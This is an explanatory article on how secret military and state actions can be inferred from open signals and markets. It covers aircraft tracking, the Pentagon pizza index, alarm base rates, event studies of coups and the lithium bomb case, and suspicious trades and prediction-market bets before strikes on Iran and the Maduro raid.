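# Machine inference of secret military and state actions from market and open signals

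## How secret military preparations leave traces outsiders can read

Governments keep many military and intelligence operations secret until they begin, and some for years afterwards. But preparing an operation requires telling people, moving aircraft and ships, and buying supplies, and outsiders can see part of that work. An open signal is data that outsiders can lawfully see or buy and that may reflect such secret activity. Possible examples include the track of a refuelling aircraft, a large bet on the date of an air strike, and a satellite photograph of a naval base. Intelligence services have used such data for generations. More recently, software has begun to collect it continuously, compare it with data from an ordinary day, and raise an alarm when something looks unusual.

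Finding a trace after an operation is much easier than recognizing it in time. After an attack, an investigator knows the date, the place and usually the attacker, and can search earlier records for anything unusual. Someone trying to give warning has none of that information, and also has to sort through all the unusual activity that is unrelated to any attack.

### What an operation needs

A state that plans an attack has to supply its forces, move them or put them on alert, and give an order. These steps involve people and machines far from where the attack is planned.

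Planners, aircrew, lawyers and allied governments learn of an operation before the public does. In the United States, some members of Congress may too, since the president must generally notify the intelligence committees before a covert action. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine 2022), a Congressional Research Service guide, recounts that Jimmy Carter did not tell Congress beforehand about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. His reason was operational security, the practice of denying an adversary clues from which it could infer the plans. Anyone who knows of an operation can talk about it or trade on it. Prices are public for shares, oil futures and prediction-market contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Some prediction markets also publish every trade.

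Military movements also leave traces in other records. Combat aircraft on long flights need tankers to refuel them in the air, and tankers often share airspace with airliners. Many tankers broadcast their identity and position through a radio system called ADS-B, whose signals hobbyists pick up with cheap receivers. Ships use a similar system called AIS. Crews can switch off either broadcast, but a row of parked aircraft is harder to hide from a commercial satellite. Troops also carry phones, whose location data is for sale. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, described reports reaching military officials that adversaries had used such data to target American forces in war zones.

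Buying and renting supplies can also leave traces. A 1990 Senate committee report, which DeVine quotes, lists the ordinary support that an American operation may need inside a target country, including leased houses, commercial property and stored vehicles. According to the report, the buyers would get these from "unwitting sources". A landlord who does not know what a lease is for has no reason to keep quiet about it, and the lease or the vehicle registration may end up in a register that others can search.

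Each of these traces also has innocent explanations. Tankers fly on exercises, officers rent flats for personal reasons, and traders without inside information make lucky guesses.

### Covert and clandestine operations

American officials distinguish covert from clandestine operations, though the words mean much the same in everyday English, and the difference affects what an outsider can usefully discover. In a covert operation, such as the CIA's part in the 1953 coup in Iran, people may see the event, but the state hides its sponsorship. In a clandestine operation, such as secret surveillance of a site in hostile territory, the state hides the act itself. An operation can be both. US law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". No statute gives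 a general definition of clandestine operations, so DeVine relies on the Defense Department's dictionary.

Preparations for an ordinary air strike are clandestine, but they only need to stay secret until the first bomb lands. A trace found a week after the strike may interest a prosecutor or a historian, but it is useless as a warning. The sponsor of a covert operation has to hide its role for much longer, so an old flight record can still expose it.

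An outsider may want to infer whether an operation is coming, when, where, and by whom, but these do not all become clear at the same time. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, then waited there for over three months. An observer in May could have made a good guess at the place and the attacker, but someone who forecast an invasion every day from then on would have been wrong about a hundred times before it happened.

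### Indicators and warning

Intelligence agencies look for signs of secret military preparations using a method called indicators and warning, or indications and warning. DVIDS's *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission*, an article from the US military's media service, describes it as a process for detecting foreign developments that could threaten American interests or citizens abroad. Analysts list the steps an adversary must take, or probably will take, before an attack, and then watch for them. American agencies began compiling such lists about the Soviet Union in about 1948, drawing on general military logic, their knowledge of Soviet doctrine and how states had behaved in recent crises.

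Indicator lists have well-known weaknesses. Even a large mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a long list, and collectors will observe even fewer. Agencies largely stopped sorting indicators into long-range and short-range ones because a step that normally comes in the last days before an attack may come months early. Signs may also become less frequent ten days or two weeks before an attack, because the forces are already in place. An analyst who reports only what is new, or software that reacts only to change, can then wrongly indicate calm when the forces are ready.

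The method was built to detect changes in an opponent's posture that make dangerous activity more likely. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz argues that it has fallen out of fashion because policymakers and the public have come to expect specific predictions of who will act, where, how, when and why. Much of the excitement about open signals rests on the same expectation. But a warning that a region has become more dangerous can be correct and useful even if it doesn't include a date.

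Individually harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, an idea often called the mosaic effect. In 1958 American analysts used a photograph of an electricity dispatching office, printed in a Soviet magazine, to help locate a uranium enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk. The picture contained no military secret, but enrichment then used enormous amounts of electricity, and someone who understood the power network could investigate where it was going. Analysts can easily miss such connections when different groups hold the pieces. Before the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, one group of American analysts worked on the Soviet Union and Berlin and another on Latin America, largely independently. It became clear only in retrospect that a Soviet announcement of raised combat readiness in September had probably coincided with the arrival of the first strategic missiles.

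An inference can be correct without serving as a warning. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found little agreement among American intelligence professionals on how to define "warning", but drew seven principles from the literature and practitioners. Two are that a warning must be communicated explicitly and must leave decision-makers time to act. Korea in 1950 shows why both matter. American forces detected Chinese troops and took prisoners in late October, and by mid-November an interagency committee had judged major Chinese intervention likely. Nobody halted the American advance, and the Chinese offensive struck on 26 November.

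### The Pentagon pizza index

The best-known popular indicator is pizza orders near the Pentagon, which are said to rise before a military crisis because staff stay at their desks and need to eat. The claim goes back to Frank Meeks, who owned dozens of Domino's outlets around Washington. He noticed a jump in orders from the CIA and the Pentagon, including 21 pizzas for the CIA in one night, just before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

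Since August 2024, an X account called Pentagon Pizza Report has used Google's "popular times" data to track how busy pizza shops near the Pentagon are. According to Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?*, phones whose owners have opted in to location history report their position by GPS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Google counts the devices inside a virtual boundary around the restaurant and compares the count with a normal day. The data therefore doesn't include orders or delivery addresses. *五角大楼“披萨指数”飙升！特朗普提前返回白宫* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), nonetheless reported a surge in orders near the Pentagon on 19 September, alongside news of security alerts from American embassies in the Middle East.

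The evidence for the index consists mostly of memorable coincidences. Activity surged at several pizzerias about an hour before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and again at one of them hours before the American strikes nine days later. Israel launched the first attack, and Iraq invaded Kuwait, so in those cases the surge in orders reflected at best what Washington had learned about another country's plans. Domestic trouble also fills offices, and the White House spent $2,600 at Domino's over three days when the Lewinsky scandal broke in January 1998. The index will rarely seem to fail if any crisis in any country counts as a success.

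A blogger tried to test the claim by recovering 648 of the account's posts and comparing reports on pizzerias with reports on a nearby gay bar, which served as a control for generally busy evenings. The comparison showed nothing unusual before the June 2025 strikes or the capture of the Venezuelan president in January 2026. This is weak evidence against the index because it covers only two events, and the account had a long gap in its posts and seems to post mainly when its owner happens to notice something.

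Vianna and Rangel (2026), in *Como medir o invisível?*, use the pizza index to teach students about proxy variables, observable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Instead of pizza data, they used daily trips on shared scooters and bicycles in Arlington, the county where the Pentagon stands, and found that these moved together in the long run with an index of American geopolitical risk. They call this a classroom example, not a definitive finding. Even if it is real, a long-run relationship would not identify the night of an attack. They also require a good proxy to have a stable relation to the hidden quantity, and the link between food orders and secret activity is easy to disturb. During the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, White House staff spread their food orders over several restaurants to avoid attention.

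Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Washingtonian that the signal is not reliable but is one of many an observer could use, which seems a fair assessment. Fedasiuk had seen no evidence that foreign services relied on it, but would have been surprised if none were trying.

### How much one alarm is worth

A list of past successes cannot settle whether a signal is useful, because it leaves out the alarms that came to nothing. A hypothetical example shows how much they matter. Suppose that a state launches an operation in 2% of weeks. An alarm sounds in 80% of the weeks before an operation and in 5% of all other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the expected counts are these:

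| Hypothetical example | Operation follows | No operation follows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate, which is how often an operation occurs regardless of any warning, is 2% here. Recall is the share of operations that a warning preceded, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of warnings that an operation followed, 16 out of 65, or about 25%. Quiet weeks far outnumber weeks with an operation, so about three in four warnings are false even though the system catches most operations and seldom gives a warning in a quiet week.

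The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the signal itself: how much more often it appears before the event than at other times. In the example it is 80% divided by 5%, which is 16. It converts the odds before an alarm into the odds after it:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Before an alarm, the odds of an operation are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 16 gives 16 to 49, again a probability of about 25%. For an alarm to mean an even chance of an operation, the likelihood ratio would have to be 49. With recall unchanged, the alarm could then sound in at most about 1.6% of ordinary weeks.

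An alarm preceded 16 of the 20 operations, so someone who studies only the operations may conclude that the signal works four times in five. Someone deciding how to respond to an alarm needs to know the chance that an operation will follow, which is one in four. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the signal's usefulness, since an analyst who never warned of anything would be right in 98% of weeks, while the alarm is right in fewer than 95%.

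If a crisis raised the base rate to 20% of weeks and the alarm performed as before, 80% of alarms would be correct. But it probably would not, because staff also work late and tankers also move during crises that end peacefully. If the alarm then sounded in half of the weeks without an operation, only about 29% of alarms would be correct.

Whether one chance in four is enough depends on the response. Those odds may justify moving aircraft out of range for a few days, but they are far too weak to justify striking first. Proctor holds that warning should focus on possibilities over probabilities, which makes sense when surprise would be ruinous and precautions are easy to take. But with 49 false alarms for every 16 correct ones, people may stop listening.

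### What automation changes

Automation has made this kind of monitoring cheap. Hamer Intelligence Services, a commercial website, advertises a free map with live military flights and more than 6,000 conflict events in over 130 countries, refreshed every four hours. Ship tracking costs $4 a month. A newsroom or a hobbyist can now watch more places than a small team of analysts could once cover by reading reports.

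*CausalAlpha* (2026) presents software that sorts each day's messages from open-source channels into five indicators of geopolitical risk. The channels include Bellingcat, WarTranslated and the Kyiv Independent, which concentrate on the Russia–Ukraine war, so 55–70% of each day's messages fall under the conflict indicator. A fast summary of what people are reporting is useful, but the energy indicator peaked in November 2025 because Russia had already attacked electrical substations.

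States also use these traces. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) cites reports from April 2026 that Chinese actors were applying AI to satellite images, ship tracks, social media and logistics data to follow and anticipate American operations in Iran in near real time. The paper treats this as a demonstration that software can infer intentions in advance, but the evidence it cites doesn't establish that. The software may have only reconstructed operations quickly, and showing that it anticipated them would require a record of its forecasts, including the wrong ones.

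Wider coverage also multiplies false alarms. A program watching 100 streams, each with the hypothetical example's 5% false-alarm rate, would produce about five false alarms in an ordinary week. Selling such systems is easier than proving that they work. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reported that retired generals and defence officials had helped a company called Rhombus sell its AI tools to the American military, and that the pitch had not always matched reality. A vendor can demonstrate a system on past crises without disclosing how often it raised an alarm in quiet weeks, which a buyer needs to know to work out its precision.

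## What stock, bond and oil prices have shown about secret decisions

A secret decision can be worth money to anyone who learns of it early. If a government privately approves a coup that will return a seized mine to its former owner, the owner's shares become more valuable, and people who know of the decision can buy them. Enough buying pushes up the price, which everyone can see. Economists have looked for such leaks in share prices since the 1950s and have found some good evidence of them, though they usually knew beforehand which dates to examine.

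### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a price moved around a particular date beyond what the rest of the market would explain. The researcher first takes an ordinary period before the event and estimates how the share normally moves with the market. In the simplest version this is a straight line:

normal return = a + b × market return

A return is the percentage change in price over a day. The number a is the share's usual daily drift, and b is its sensitivity to the market. The researcher then subtracts the normal return from the actual one for each day around the event, which leaves the abnormal return:

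abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

If a is 0 and b is 1.2, then on a day when the market gains 1% and the share gains 3%, the abnormal return is 1.8%. News may take several days to affect a price, so analysts add up the abnormal returns over a short window. The total is called the cumulative abnormal return.

The last step is to compare that total with what chance produces. If daily abnormal returns are independent and have a standard deviation of s, their sum over k days has a standard deviation of s × √k:

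test statistic = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (s × √k)

Suppose s, the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns, is 1.5%, and the share gains an abnormal 3.6% over four days. The test statistic is 3.6 ÷ (1.5 × √4), or 1.2, and chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in nine. Researchers therefore prefer to average many events, so that chance movements cancel out. Even a very clear result shows only that the price moved unusually, not who traded or what they knew.

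### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In an early case from 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND research institute in California, used share prices to infer which material fuelled the new American hydrogen bomb. His colleague Herman Kahn would not tell him, so Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. One company, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen far more than the others. He circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", now lost, which the head of RAND told him to suppress.

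Armen Alchian correctly identified lithium as the hydrogen bomb's fuel from stock prices. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off Castle Bravo, its first test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel, which was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed Alchian's study from old newspaper price lists. Lithium Corporation shares gained 48% in the three weeks after the test and ended March up 28%, compared with 2.3% for the Dow Jones average. Over all of 1954 they returned 461%, compared with 61–64% for the three other metal producers in the study.

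Newhard regards this as confirmation, but the prices don't match Alchian's own account of when the rise happened:

| | Alchian's recollection | Prices that Newhard found |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer 1953 | $2 or $3 in August | Low of $3.50 in mid-September |
| December 1953 | About $13 | $5.125 at the end of the month |
| Just before the test | No figure | $8.875 |
| After the test | Price stabilised | $13.125 on 23 March, $28.75 at the end of 1954 |

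Alchian remembered writing the memo in January, before the test. By the end of December the shares had only returned to about their price at the start of 1953, and the large rise began in January. Either he wrote the memo later than he remembered, or he based it on a much smaller price movement. He gave these accounts decades afterwards, so a mistake about dates would not be surprising. The timing matters because a price that doubled before the test suggests a leak, while one that doubled afterwards may reflect newspaper reports.

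Investors also had public reasons to buy. On 30 November 1953 the company reported nine-month profits almost seven times those of a year earlier. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in hydrogen bombs in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called the metal the key to a new, top-secret bomb that was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones. Alchian's task was also easier than most because he knew that a bomb was in development and only had to use prices to choose among four or five candidate metals.

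### Coups that the CIA authorised in secret

Stronger evidence comes from the Cold War. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, took the dates of secret decisions from declassified documents and examined how share prices moved at the time. Five countries met their criteria, which were that the CIA had tried to overthrow the government, that the CIA's planning papers had become public, and that the government had seized property from a publicly traded company.

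A date counted as an authorisation if a head of government, a minister or an intelligence chief approved a coup, or if officials set aside at least $1 million for one. The economists also included decisions to cancel an operation, which should lower the price. They added the killing of the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba in January 1961, which stayed secret for almost a month. This gave them 22 events.

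A company that had lost most of its assets had more to gain from a coup than one that had lost a few warehouses. The study therefore measured each company's exposure, meaning the value of the seized assets divided by the company's market value before the nationalising government came to power. It then estimated the normal return and the effect of the secret decision together:

daily return = normal return + g × exposure

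The second term applies only on days in the window after an authorisation. The normal return depends on four factors, including the overall market and recent share momentum. Multiplying g by the number of days in the window gives the cumulative abnormal return for a company that had lost everything.

| Country | Companies | Events | Abnormal return over 4 days, if fully nationalised |
|---|---|---:|---:|
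| Iran, 1953 | Anglo-Iranian Oil | 3 | 7.4% |
| Guatemala, 1952–54 | United Fruit | 4 | 16.5% |
| Congo, 1960–61 | Union Minière | 5 | 22.7% |
| Cuba, 1960–62 | 11, including American Sugar Refining | 6 | −1.4% |
| Chile, 1970–73 | 6, including Anaconda and Kennecott | 4 | 1.7% |

The average across the five countries was 9.4% over four days and 13.4% over sixteen. Each country has equal weight, so most of the average comes from Congo and Guatemala. The effect was statistically clear in Guatemala and Iran, weaker in Congo and indistinguishable from zero in Chile.

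Several checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation. In 18 of the 22 events, the four-day return was above the median for an ordinary period, which would happen by chance about 0.35% of the time. Similar companies in the same industries didn't react. When the economists moved the dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction, the effect disappeared. But it remained when they dropped every day on which the *New York Times* mentioned both the country and its leader, although this removed more than two-thirds of the data and all the Congo events. After officials secretly cancelled an operation, the shares of a fully exposed company would have fallen by 11.7% in four days, which is particularly hard to explain without a leak.

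Cuba showed no effect even after sixteen days. Dube and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that so many people already expected an American attack that another authorisation wasn't news. President Kennedy reportedly complained that Fidel Castro didn't need spies because he could read the newspapers. The other is that traders doubted the operation would succeed. Both explanations are plausible, but the economists proposed them after seeing the result and could not choose between them.

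The study concludes that classified information reached traders, perhaps through the companies themselves and perhaps through wider social circles. Some officials had close ties to the companies. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, had been on United Fruit's board, according to the study, and the Belgian minister behind one of the Congo plots was the nephew of a Union Minière administrator. In the four cases where the coup succeeded, the secret authorisations accounted for about three times as much of the rise in share prices as the coups themselves. But the study could not identify any trader or the source of any leak.

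These prices would still have given the Guatemalan government very little warning. United Fruit had lost only about 15% of its value to the seizures, so the estimated rise in its actual share price was about 2.4% over four days. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.2%, or about 2.3% over four days, so a rise that large would occur by chance in roughly one four-day period in seven. Anglo-Iranian's estimated rise of 2.3% was even smaller relative to its usual fluctuations. The economists found the pattern only by averaging many events, which required knowing dates that the CIA was keeping secret at the time.

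### Short selling before 7 October 2023

Researchers have also looked for signs that traders knew about armed groups' attacks in advance. In *Trading on Terror?*, Jackson and Mitts (2023) argued that some traders had known about Hamas's attack on Israel and profited from it. Their main evidence was short selling of a fund that trades in New York and tracks Israeli shares. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. In September, traders sold short an average of 1,581 of the fund's shares a day (The Economist, *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?*). On 2 October, five days before the attack, they sold short over 200,000 (Al-Monitor, *Did investors profit from Hamas attack on Israel?*, 2023).

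That day ranked 30th for short selling among 3,570 trading days since 2009, and Jackson and Mitts consider so high a rank extremely unlikely to be chance. But an alert set at that level would have gone off about twice a year, and most of those days did not precede anything like the October attack. Short selling reached a similar level on 3 April 2023, around the time Hamas was reportedly planning a comparable assault, which Jackson and Mitts treat as support for their interpretation. Israel was also in a political crisis over judicial reform that spring, which gave investors another reason to bet against its companies.

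Short-selling figures are ambiguous too. A dealer who sells a customer shares that the dealer doesn't yet own also records a short sale, even though the customer is betting that the price will rise. Jackson and Mitts think a few large trades explain the short sales on 2 October better than routine dealing does, and they found that investors had borrowed a larger share of the fund just before the attack. They also found unusual trading in options that expired on 13 October, but no overall increase in short selling of Israeli companies on American exchanges.

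The paper's most dramatic claim, in its first version, was that new short sales of one bank, Leumi, made a profit of 3.2 billion shekels, or about $865 million. Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War* reported that this figure was a hundred times too high. Tel Aviv quotes share prices in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel, and the corrected paper puts the profit at 30 million shekels. Yaniv Pagot, the exchange's head of trading, rejected the idea that traders linked to terrorists could have placed such a large bet unnoticed, according to Future of Capitalism (2023). The paper's authors corrected it on 7 December but maintained that the pattern deserved investigation, according to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*.

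The correction doesn't affect the fund data, but Jackson and Mitts call their results preliminary and could not link the trades to anyone. They also note that several academic studies found abnormal options trading before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had access to trading records, examined more than 9.5 million trades and reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of anyone with advance knowledge trying to profit on American markets.

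### Oil trades before announcements on Iran

In 2026 traders made large bets on oil minutes before news about the war between the United States and Iran. On 23 March, Donald Trump's deadline for Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz was about to expire, and he had threatened to destroy Iranian power plants. According to Reuters' *Traders bet $500 million on oil price just before Trump's post* (2026), 5,100 oil futures contracts, each for 1,000 barrels, changed hands between 10:49 and 10:50 GMT, and most of the activity was selling. At 11:05 Trump announced a five-day delay to the strikes, and Brent crude fell by as much as 15% within minutes.

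Roytburg valued the oil trades at about $580 million in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman calls it 'treason'* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that within two minutes, traders sold at least 6 million barrels, more than 8.5 times the typical volume, and over $2 billion in S&P 500 futures also changed hands. Tim Skirrow of the consultancy Energy Aspects told Bloomberg that someone "got very lucky or knew something" (quoted in Oil & Gas Watch, *Trump Administration works to kill report on suspiciously timed oil trades*, 2026).

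Similar trades preceded a ceasefire announcement on 7 April and further price falls on 17 and 21 April. One well-timed sale could easily be luck, especially on the day of a public deadline and in a market where volumes had doubled since the war began, but a series of them is harder to explain that way. Dawn's *Oil-price bets ahead of Iran war news totalled $7bn, reporting shows* (2026) relays a Reuters analysis in which such trades totalled up to $7 billion in March and April, across several exchanges and fuels. Cooper and Zhdannikov, who reported the analysis for Reuters, wrote that the profits could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

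If there was a leak, it could have come from outside Washington. A $760 million bet on falling oil prices came about 20 minutes before Iran's foreign minister announced that the strait was open, according to Newsquawk's *Investors placed USD 760mln bet on falling oil price*. Officials, negotiators and their staff in several countries might have known about such decisions beforehand.

Investigators have learned more about the 23 March trades than the public has. Analysts at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, identified participants in the trades and formally referred the matter for enforcement. A senior adviser to the agency's chairman then ordered a supervisor to retract the referral, according to Anadolu's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. An agency official said the analysis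 had concentrated on the United States and the leadership wanted a broader international review. Brent futures trade in London, and American regulators typically need British help to get the records, as Hedgeweek notes. That is a practical reason for a broader review, but it doesn't explain why the referral had to be withdrawn first.

TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* (19 November 2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement director has since said the agency's investigation remains open. The Justice Department is reportedly investigating as well. The repeated timing makes informed trading more likely than a single coincidence would, but proving it would require showing what the traders knew.

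An outsider watching on 23 March would have had about 15 minutes between the selling and the announcement. The selling might have suggested good news about the war, but it could equally have come from an oil producer locking in $112 a barrel before the deadline.

### Why bond markets miss wars

*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017), by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war beforehand and then reacted with surprise when it began. The study used government bond yields around conflicts between 1816 and 2007. A yield is the return that investors demand for lending to a government. It should rise when they expect a war, because war is expensive and makes default or inflation more likely. If secrets regularly reached prices, markets should have been better at anticipating wars.

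This is consistent with the coup study, because a few well-connected buyers can move the shares of one company, while the market for a country's debt is much larger and also responds to taxes, inflation and interest rates. Governments that notice rising yields or other signs of danger may also negotiate and avoid war, so the wars that happen are disproportionately ones that people failed to foresee. Market prices may therefore be a somewhat better guide to danger than the record of actual wars suggests. Even so, steady bond prices are weak evidence that no attack is coming.

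### Searching for a leak without a date

Without a known date, an observer has to start with a price movement and work out whether a secret decision caused it. Most movements have other causes. Jackson and Mitts cite an estimate by the economists Cutler, Poterba and Summers that even major political and military news explains only a small part of the movement in share prices. Much trading is also hedging, in which a company or fund protects itself against a loss without any inside knowledge.

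False alarms also increase with the number of assets watched. A program that follows 500 shares and flags any daily rise that would occur by chance 1% of the time will raise about 1,250 false alarms in a trading year. To raise only one a year, it would have to flag only rises with a 1 in 125,000 probability of occurring by chance, which means about 4.3 standard deviations if returns follow a bell curve. United Fruit would then have had to rise by about 10% in four days to be flagged, four times the estimated effect of a coup authorisation. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the threshold would have to be even higher.

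Anomaly-detection software can reduce this problem. It can estimate the usual volume for each asset at each minute of the day, adjust for recent market volatility, and flag whatever remains unexplained. This is the same subtraction as in an event study, repeated continuously for thousands of assets. The software can also check whether public news explains a movement. Dube and colleagues used a simple script to count newspaper articles, but a language model can assess their relevance. Such software could have flagged the oil sales of 23 March within about a minute.

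A program would have had much more trouble recognising the trades as a leak. It has very few confirmed cases of trading on secret military decisions to learn from, so it can mostly report only that something is unusual. Public data from share and futures exchanges also doesn't show who is trading, so Reuters could not identify participants as the CFTC's analysts could. Prediction markets that publish each account's trades give outside investigators considerably more information.

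## Bets placed before military operations, case by case

The prediction market Polymarket publishes every account's trades but not the owners' names, so outsiders can reconstruct a well-timed bet without knowing who placed it. Such bets preceded at least four military operations in 2025 and 2026, and two of these cases have led to criminal charges.

### How a prediction market works

A typical contract is a bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will strike Iran by 28 February. Traders buy "Yes" or "No" from one another, and the platform collects fees. Once the outcome is clear, each winning contract pays $1 and each losing contract pays nothing. A price of 10 cents for "Yes" therefore implies about a 10% chance of the event.

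The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives a simple example. At 10 cents, $1,000 buys 10,000 contracts, which pay $10,000 if the event happens, for a profit of $9,000. Leaving out fees, the general rule is:

profit if right = stake × (1 ÷ price − 1)

Someone who bought at 10 cents can sell at 60 before the outcome is known if other traders come to expect the event. A large purchase also raises the price, because only a few people will sell at 10 cents and the buyer must offer more to attract more sellers.

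Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows what each wallet bought, when and at what price. A wallet is a pseudonymous account, and one person can run several. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, is regulated in the United States and checks customers' identities. Polymarket blocks Americans from its offshore exchange, but Minter (2026) points out in *Diamond Hands, War Plans* that they can easily get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

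Knowing the date of an attack is especially valuable because contracts on a single day are cheap. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, using only trades from the first half of each contract's trading period:

| Period covered | Contracts | Average price of "Yes" | Profit on a winning $1,000 bet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One day | 34 | 10 cents | $9,000 |
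| More than a day, up to a week | 8 | 25 cents | $3,000 |
| More than a week | 14 | 43 cents | $1,325 |

Someone who is 80% sure of an attack can expect to gain $7 for each dollar staked at 10 cents, but only 86 cents for each dollar staked at 43 cents. A short delay makes a single-day contract worthless. Polymarket often also offers a deadline ladder, a set of contracts on whether the same event will happen by each of several dates. A trader who fears a delay can pay more for a later deadline.

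### Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025

In early 2026 Israeli authorities charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. Circlo, a website that covered the case, reported that the two made more than $150,000 in combined profits. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, also describes one reservist and one civilian, but Minter writes that several reservists were arrested. None of these accounts gives the times or prices of the bets, so they don't show how much warning the bets could have given an observer.

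Analysts have reconstructed the betting before the American strike later that month in much more detail. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites between 18:40 and 19:05 Washington time on Saturday 21 June. Polymarket had a series of markets on the strike, with deadlines from Thursday to Monday. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective searched them for long-shot bets, which it defined as at least $2,500 staked by one wallet within an hour at 35 cents or less a contract. It found 19 such bets, totalling $164,292, in the Saturday, Sunday and Monday markets, mostly in the hours before the strike. Eight wallets together made $1.8 million, and one of them made nearly $500,000. If all the profit came from these bets, the wallets paid an average of about 8 cents a contract.

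The perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because a strike on Saturday made all three contracts pay, so the eight wallets' bets depended on only one event. The earlier contracts, for Thursday and Friday, provide better evidence. They attracted just one long-shot "Yes" bet, placed when the Friday contract opened, whereas people guessing from day to day would probably have bet on those contracts too and lost money. Four of the eight winning wallets also held almost all their contracts until the end, although many traders sell when the price rises. Israeli attacks had already made American action more likely, but the Collective argues that the timing was hard to guess because the United States used decoy bombers and long-range stealth aircraft.

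The Austrian newspaper Der Standard examined two of the accounts that bet on the strike, in an article republished as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*. "Skoobidoobnj" started betting about ten hours beforehand, staked nearly $9,000 at odds of about one in ten and won over $100,000. "0xoracle" staked almost $4,000, placed its last bet an hour before the strike and won over $20,000.

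Der Standard treats 0xoracle as a presumed insider, partly because these were the account's first bets. That evening, after the bombing, the account also staked more than $14,000 on the destruction of Fordow, one of the sites. That later bet didn't require advance knowledge of the attack. Skoobidoobnj went on betting on elections and headlines, which fits a regular gambler at least as well as an official who knew one secret. The newspaper could not reach either user, and the trading record doesn't show what they knew.

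### The capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026

American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. Burdensome-Mix, a Polymarket account opened about a week earlier, made over $400,000 from the raid. According to NPR's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026), the analytics company Chainalysis could not identify the account's owner, but it noticed that the account was cashing out through American cryptocurrency exchanges, which suggested that the owner was making little effort to hide.

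In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a Special Forces master sergeant stationed at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the raid from about 8 December and opened a Polymarket account around 26 December. He then allegedly placed about 13 "Yes" bets on four contracts. These covered whether, by 31 January, Maduro would be out of power, American forces would be in Venezuela, the United States would invade, and Trump would invoke war powers.

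Van Dyke allegedly started with small bets of $96 on 27 December and about $1,323 on 30 December, according to Al Jazeera's *US soldier charged with using Polymarket to bet on Nicolas Maduro abduction*. The last bets came on the evening of 2 January, hours before the raid.

NPR reports that the account staked its $32,000 on Maduro's removal hours before Trump ordered the operation. The bettor therefore could not have been trading on the order. Someone involved in the planning could have known that the force was ready, but the president still had to approve the mission. Minter cites media reports that the troops had also waited days for good weather. The bets had a deadline of 31 January, so they would still have paid out if the raid had been delayed by several weeks.

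Advance knowledge of the raid would not have guaranteed a win on every contract. Polymarket decided that the operation was not an invasion and settled its Venezuela invasion contract as "No", according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*.

Published figures for the winnings differ, mostly because they measure different things. The CFTC, which has brought a separate civil case, counts only the profit on the contract about Maduro's removal by 31 January, according to the law firm Baker Botts. An early Axios report, *$30,000 Maduro bet sparks debate over insider trading in prediction markets*, gave a larger sum that appears to be the full payout, including the stake.

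| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Justice Department | $409,881 | Profit on all the bets, from a total stake of $33,034 |
| CFTC | Over $404,000 | Profit on Maduro's removal by 31 January |
| Axios | $436,760 | Apparently the payout on that contract |
| Mitts and Ofir | About $485,000 | Profit from a stake of $38,500 |

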